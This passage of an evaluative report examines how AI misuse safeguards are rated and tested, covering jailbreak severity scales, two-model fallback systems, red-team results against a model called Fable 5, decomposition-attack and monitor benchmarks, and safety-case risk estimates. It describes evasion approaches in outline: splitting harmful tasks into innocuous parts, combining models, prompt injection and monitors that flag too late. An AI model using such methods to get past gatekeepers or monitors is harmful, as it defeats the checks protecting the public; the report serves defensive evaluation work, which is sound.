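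The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. People can then raise that level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

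If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that was public, easy to use and broad could score high on three axes even if it produced nothing that isn't already in a textbook. The rule is sensible, but a rater who sees even a small gain in that jailbreak has to count all the points from the other axes, so two raters who almost agree about the gain could end up several levels apart.

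Amazon's finding would be hard to grade because the capability gain is in dispute. On Anthropic's evidence, the gain was zero, so the finding would be CJS-0 no matter how easy the technique was or how many newspapers described it. If the bypass opened all of the model's cyber abilities, the gain would be near the top of the scale. With a shared scale, both sides would have known to test the capability gain, but they would still have had to run the test.

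### The same finding at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, to show how existing tools affect a jailbreak's rating. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If a jailbroken model does the same thing today, the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

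A rating therefore needs a date, and developers have to revisit it. An unfixed jailbreak may become less severe because public tools improve. It can also become more severe when a developer puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards, since the same technique may now give users much more than public tools do.

### Applying the scale to two models

With a fallback system, attackers can already use the weaker model, so the baseline has to include its help. Suppose an attacker can complete 30 out of 100 harmful tasks with free tools, 35 with the fallback model's help, and 60 with a jailbroken version of the stronger model. The jailbreak adds 25 tasks (60 minus 35). Brown and colleagues measured uplift the same way in their experiments on combining models.

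Now suppose the developer upgrades the fallback, as Anthropic did for Fable's biology requests, and attackers can complete 50 tasks with its help. The same jailbreak now adds only ten tasks, so it gets a lower score for capability gain, even though attackers can do more harm without a jailbreak than they could before the upgrade. Because the scale grades only the bypass, not the whole system, a developer would also have to compare the fallback model with tools from outside the company to see the effect of the upgrade.

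The grade of a bypass also depends on whether the baseline includes what other models do only after a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If jailbroken rivals count as existing tools, poor security at one company makes a jailbreak at another look less serious, and two companies with weak safeguards could each use the other as an excuse. In its June statement, Anthropic used the stricter comparison, saying that other public models found the flaws without a bypass. That seems the better rule for judging a developer's safeguards, though a real attacker would be willing to pay $300 to jailbreak a rival model.

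The scale is poorly suited to decomposition attacks. If a weaker model could also supply each part of a harmful task, every part has a capability gain of zero and the scoring stops, even if the parts are dangerous together. The draft lets raters raise a level when a jailbreak combines with other known ones, but this doesn't cover an attacker who sends only permitted requests, because that attacker hasn't used a jailbreak.

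### Who sets the baseline

In June, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and announced the result. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a jailbreak scale owned by AI developers will lack credibility, just as software companies' scores for flaws in their own products would. The writer would prefer that an independent body own the scale, such as OWASP, which publishes software security standards. He or she helped found OWASP's own project for scoring AI flaws and admits to being biased.

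The article's second criticism is that the draft ignores what a jailbroken model can access. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, had a similar weakness, and US federal agencies recently stopped using it to set repair deadlines.

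The think tank CNAS (2026) would give the government a larger role. It recommends a formal process for collecting reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and deciding how to respond, with monthly meetings between developers, CAISI and the NSA. Such a process could have prevented some of the confusion in June if the government had told developers what it had found.

Outside researchers can also challenge a developer's rating if they are free to publish. Anthropic's reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and publish it once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises this openness but notes that the programme does not pay for findings, and calls for a similar one covering areas such as biological weapons.

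In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers would still write the rules for grading failures in their own models.

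## How a system of two models is tested as a whole

A severity rating covers one bypass at a time. A developer has to test the two models and the gatekeeper together to find out what the whole system lets people do, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail in combination.

The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1 before its release in September 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining Fable's answers to permitted questions with the work of a less capable model. A test of Fable alone would have counted all four sessions as successes for the safeguards.

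Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided. If so, Fable added little and the four exploits are of little concern. Checking this prediction would mean giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable.

Separate tests also miss weaknesses that the parts share. Suppose that, tested separately, a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model behind it answers 10%. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful requests succeed. If the same disguised requests get past both, as many as 10% could succeed. The separate test results would be the same in either case.

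The handover between models can cause problems too. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and fallback switched on, the system behaved slightly worse on several measures because the fallback models are less well aligned. Those models are also less able to help with anything dangerous, so the net effect on safety is unclear.

### Comparing three levels of access

A test of the whole system needs three results for the same harmful tasks: what a user achieves with the weaker model alone, with the full gated system, and with the stronger model and no gatekeeper. Suppose these are 10%, 14% and 60%. The stronger model could add 50 percentage points and the system lets through four of them, so the gatekeeper leaks 8% of the difference:

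leak = (gated − weak) / (unrestricted − weak)

Testers measuring the gated result should be allowed to do what real attackers do, such as rewording requests, opening new accounts and doing part of the work with a free model. The baseline then has to include the same free model.

The comparison is informative only if the two models differ enough on the chosen tasks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 compares Mythos 5 without safeguards to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and the differences range from slight to very large.

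| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| ExploitBench, share of the stages of an exploit reached | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| CyberGym, reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

On CyberGym, the user's score would rise by less than six points even if the gatekeeper let every request through to the stronger model. The Firefox test is much better suited to testing the system as a whole.

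Anthropic didn't publish the gated result for any of these tests. It inferred from how consistently the classifiers fired that Fable with fallback matches Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. By then, Fable might have done useful work for Opus to build on. Anthropic does report in the launch announcement that Fable made no progress on a set of cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked it outright, which is some reassurance. Even so, testing this directly would mean letting Opus take over the unfinished tasks and scoring the result.

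### Four things to measure

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful success | The share of harmful tasks that a user completes by any route through the system |
| False blocks | The share of harmless requests that the gatekeeper keeps from the stronger model |
| Time to detection | How far a harmful task has progressed when the system steps in |
| Useful work lost | The harmless tasks that the stronger model would have completed but the gated system doesn't |

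Harmful success is different from the share of requests the system answers, because a model can refuse nine requests out of ten and still supply the one piece of information an attacker was missing, or answer all ten without giving any real help.

False blocks are easy to confuse with lost useful work. Suppose a gatekeeper sends 50 of 1,000 harmless programming jobs to the weaker model. The weaker model completes 35 of them, and the stronger model would have completed 45. The false-block rate is 5%, but users lose only ten completed jobs, or 1% of the total. If the 50 jobs were advanced biology research, the weaker model might complete almost none of them.

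Refusal rates can hide this loss. In Anthropic's tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.49% in Claude's app, the same as Opus 4.8. But if Fable's classifiers send a request to Opus and Opus answers it, that presumably doesn't count as a refusal.

### How Anthropic tested Fable 5

Anthropic and outside testers attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards before release. The tests differed in which model people attacked, how hard they tried to evade the safeguards, and what happened after a flag.

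| Test | Model | Attempts at evasion | After a flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations in the launch announcement | Fable 5 | None | Block | No progress |
| Single harmful requests | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | Not stated | No compliance |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns, with restarts | Block | 5% of tasks completed |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 | Block | Two narrow jailbreaks |
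| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | Block | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Not stated | Partial success |
| Audit of misuse | Fable 5 | About 440 simulated investigations | Fallback | Less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 |

The automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse. It tried to get each model to complete short hacking tasks, and could split a task into smaller pieces or go back to an earlier point after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. These results are good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are much stricter than those of the earlier models.

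The test left out the fallback to Opus 4.8, so the whole system's rate of harmful success on these tasks is probably closer to 57% than 5%. That is tolerable, because anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly and some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic also chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so the test measured how well the safeguards resist evasion rather than how much Fable adds to an attacker's abilities.

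The public bug bounty paid people to find jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 rather than Fable, according to the system card. Anthropic's launch announcement says the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks "in over 1,000 hours of testing", while the system card puts the effort at roughly 1,000 hours. The safeguards used the same classifier as Fable's, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus because the probe, which screens traffic first, reads the model's internal activity. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks.

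Nobody succeeded in the private competition against Fable itself. But if each submission had a 0.15% chance of success, there would still be a 5% chance of no successes in 2,000. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they rarely are, and a real attacker might lose the account long before making 1,000 attempts. But participants also faced limits that a real attacker might not, since they couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. They could consult other models, but the tested model had to do the key intellectual work, so the rules excluded combining models in the way that later succeeded against Fable 5.1.

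The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The Institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and thought that changes to its method might make the jailbreak reliable on long tasks. It also warned against comparing Fable with other models by how long the jailbreak took, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

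An unnamed partner, by contrast, got no harmful answers from single requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks. The techniques probably explain the difference, since developers can train their classifiers on public jailbreaks. Testing known jailbreaks is a reasonable minimum, but it gives little evidence of whether the system would block a new one that a skilled person could devise in an afternoon.

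Other outside teams mostly attacked the Opus 4.8 variant. Trajectory Labs found a way to make it exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt the method to the final safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE couldn't complete any of the tasks but found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. These results broadly support that expectation for complete attacks, but the Institute needed only a few hours to get single answers, which is evidence against it.

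Only the audit in the last row of the table left fallback on and so tested the two models together. An AI investigator tried to draw Fable into misuse, and Fable fell back to Opus in more than half of the transcripts. Anthropic, which calls the audit lightweight, graded how far each system cooperated with misuse, not whether anyone could have completed a harmful task with its help.

### DecompBench and harmless-looking parts

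Public benchmarks let outsiders compare systems on the same tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, which tests AI agents against decomposition attacks. Its 253 tasks take place in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a chat service. They cover eight kinds of harm, including financial crime, data theft and tampering with audit records.

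The researchers gave each part by itself to three small classifiers (guard models), which on average classified between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts as harmless. Each task has about six parts, so if the guards flag 3% of parts independently, they would flag at least one part in about 17% of the tasks. Whether that is enough to stop an attacker depends on what the system does after a single flag.

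Seven agents then attempted each task, once as a whole and once in parts, carrying no memory of the conversation from one part to the next. An attack succeeded only if the agent met every condition for the task. Simple rules checked about three quarters of these conditions, such as whether a particular row had appeared in a database.

| | Whole task | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3% to 96.4% | 5.5% to 16.6% |
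| Completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7% to 68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When an attack split into parts failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, and refusals accounted for at most a third of the failures. A developer shouldn't count those mistakes as safety, since a better agent might not make them. But the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer attacks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

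DecompBench uses a small Llama model with its refusals removed as a baseline. The model never refused and never completed a whole task, but the researchers didn't test it on the separate parts, so the benchmark doesn't show how much an attacker gains from using a strong model for them. Jones and colleagues included that comparison in their experiments on combining models. DecompBench also has one agent do all the parts, and it can't measure false blocks because it includes only harmful tasks. To test a gated system, a developer could keep DecompBench's tasks, add harmless ones that need the same operations, and run them all at the three levels of access.

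### Catching harm in time

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues mainly measures time to detection. It contains about 6,200 agent transcripts, including attacks split into parts, harmless counterparts, and cases where the agent refused. The researchers marked a harm window in each attack, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent agrees to send a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag between those messages counts as timely, but one at message 71 is too late because the passwords have already been sent.

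The best monitor under this scheme is the one most likely to raise its first flag inside the window while staying within the benchmark's 10% limit on false alarms. The table shows results for four monitors, all using the same Gemma 4 model, on attacks split into parts.

| What the monitor does | Attacks flagged at any point | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
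| Reads everything so far and judges the purpose of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Picks out suspicious passages, then scores them | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The two columns can use different thresholds, so they don't divide up the same set of flags. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early, which for a gatekeeper is much less serious than coming too late and is often an advantage. The second monitor usually flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it, which is when a gatekeeper should decide. Only one of the 21 early flags that the researchers examined came before anything harmful had appeared. The low scores in the last column therefore understate how useful these monitors would be at the gate, though early interruptions would be more disruptive for an autonomous agent on a long job.

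The same benchmark tests prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for the user's. The monitor that judged the purpose of the requests was barely better than chance at recognising these attacks, while the one that judged the agent's actions recognised nearly all of them. A gatekeeper that checks only what the user asks for could also miss them.

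Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused immediately. Most of the monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, and the benchmark counts those flags as false alarms. A developer that tracks accounts over time might not consider them false alarms, because a refused request for malware is still evidence about the person who made it.

One model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools, and other models marked where the harm began in the attacks that were split into parts. The attacks are also fixed in advance, whereas real attackers change their approach after being blocked. A good score here is therefore weaker evidence than a good result from a day of testing by a skilled red team.

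### Turning measurements into a safety case

A developer still has to decide whether a leak of, say, 8% is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant. The example follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, plans what evidence to collect, collects it, and assembles the argument.

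In the example, a novice with less than $30,000 spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after a given number of hours. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds the time they would have lost to each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

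The next step converts evasion time into a chance of success. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

p_gated(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

where p is the chance of causing the harm after a given time. For example, if someone needs 50 answers and would ask five questions a day, they need ten days without safeguards. If evasion takes another 20 days, they reach the same chance of success on day 30, and many people will have given up by then.

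Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, and the average chance of success is 1% with no assistant, 5% with an unrestricted one and 1.5% with a gated one. The expected damage is then $10 million, $50 million and $15 million a year, so releasing the gated assistant adds $5 million. The developer compares that with a limit it set beforehand.

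Their baseline is a world without the assistant, whereas the leak calculation uses the weaker model as its baseline. A developer of a two-model system needs both baselines. If the weaker model already adds $20 million of damage a year, even a perfect gatekeeper in front of the stronger model won't reduce that damage.

The argument also has to hold after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing and promises to fix problems, or restrict access, within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave those cases open.

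This model of misuse assumes that safeguards make each request take longer to get through but don't change which requests people make or their order. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a task into different requests that may never trigger a safeguard. The hours a red team spends getting past safeguards would then be a poor guide to how long the task would take that person. A red team could partly correct for this if it were allowed to complete the harmful task by any means, including with a second model.

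The numbers for attempts, damage and persistence come largely from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally better than no model. That seems right if the developer publishes the assumptions, because critics can then see which ones the conclusion depends on. For Fable 5, Anthropic has published many of the inputs but no curve of tasks completed against hours spent, which would be the most useful addition.

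### What outside testers need

Outsiders can check a developer's argument only if they have enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time, and describes three levels. At the lowest, testers send requests, read the answers and get minimal information. At the middle level, they also get substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. At the highest, they get full access to those workings and permission to retrain the model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the word. The three levels are an attempt to define it.

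Testers of a gated system need access to the public product exactly as users get it, with fallback on, and to the stronger model without the gatekeeper. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard worked or because the model couldn't do what was asked. Seeing which classifier fired and when would also help. Testers often have little time. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

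The access most useful to testers is also the most dangerous if it is misused or leaked. A tester with the unrestricted model could use it for a real attack, and a leaked list of the classifiers' weaknesses would help the people the gatekeeper is meant to stop. Testers who work for several developers might carry technical secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and interfaces that never expose the weights. These precautions take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues also suggest confidentiality agreements, which could keep the public from learning what the testers found.

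Restrictions on access limited the evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic says that the private bug bounty's short duration and its checks on participants reduced the number of attempts on the model. Most of the other outside testing used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. This kept an unreleased model away from thousands of strangers, but the largest body of outside testing is therefore evidence about a slightly different system.
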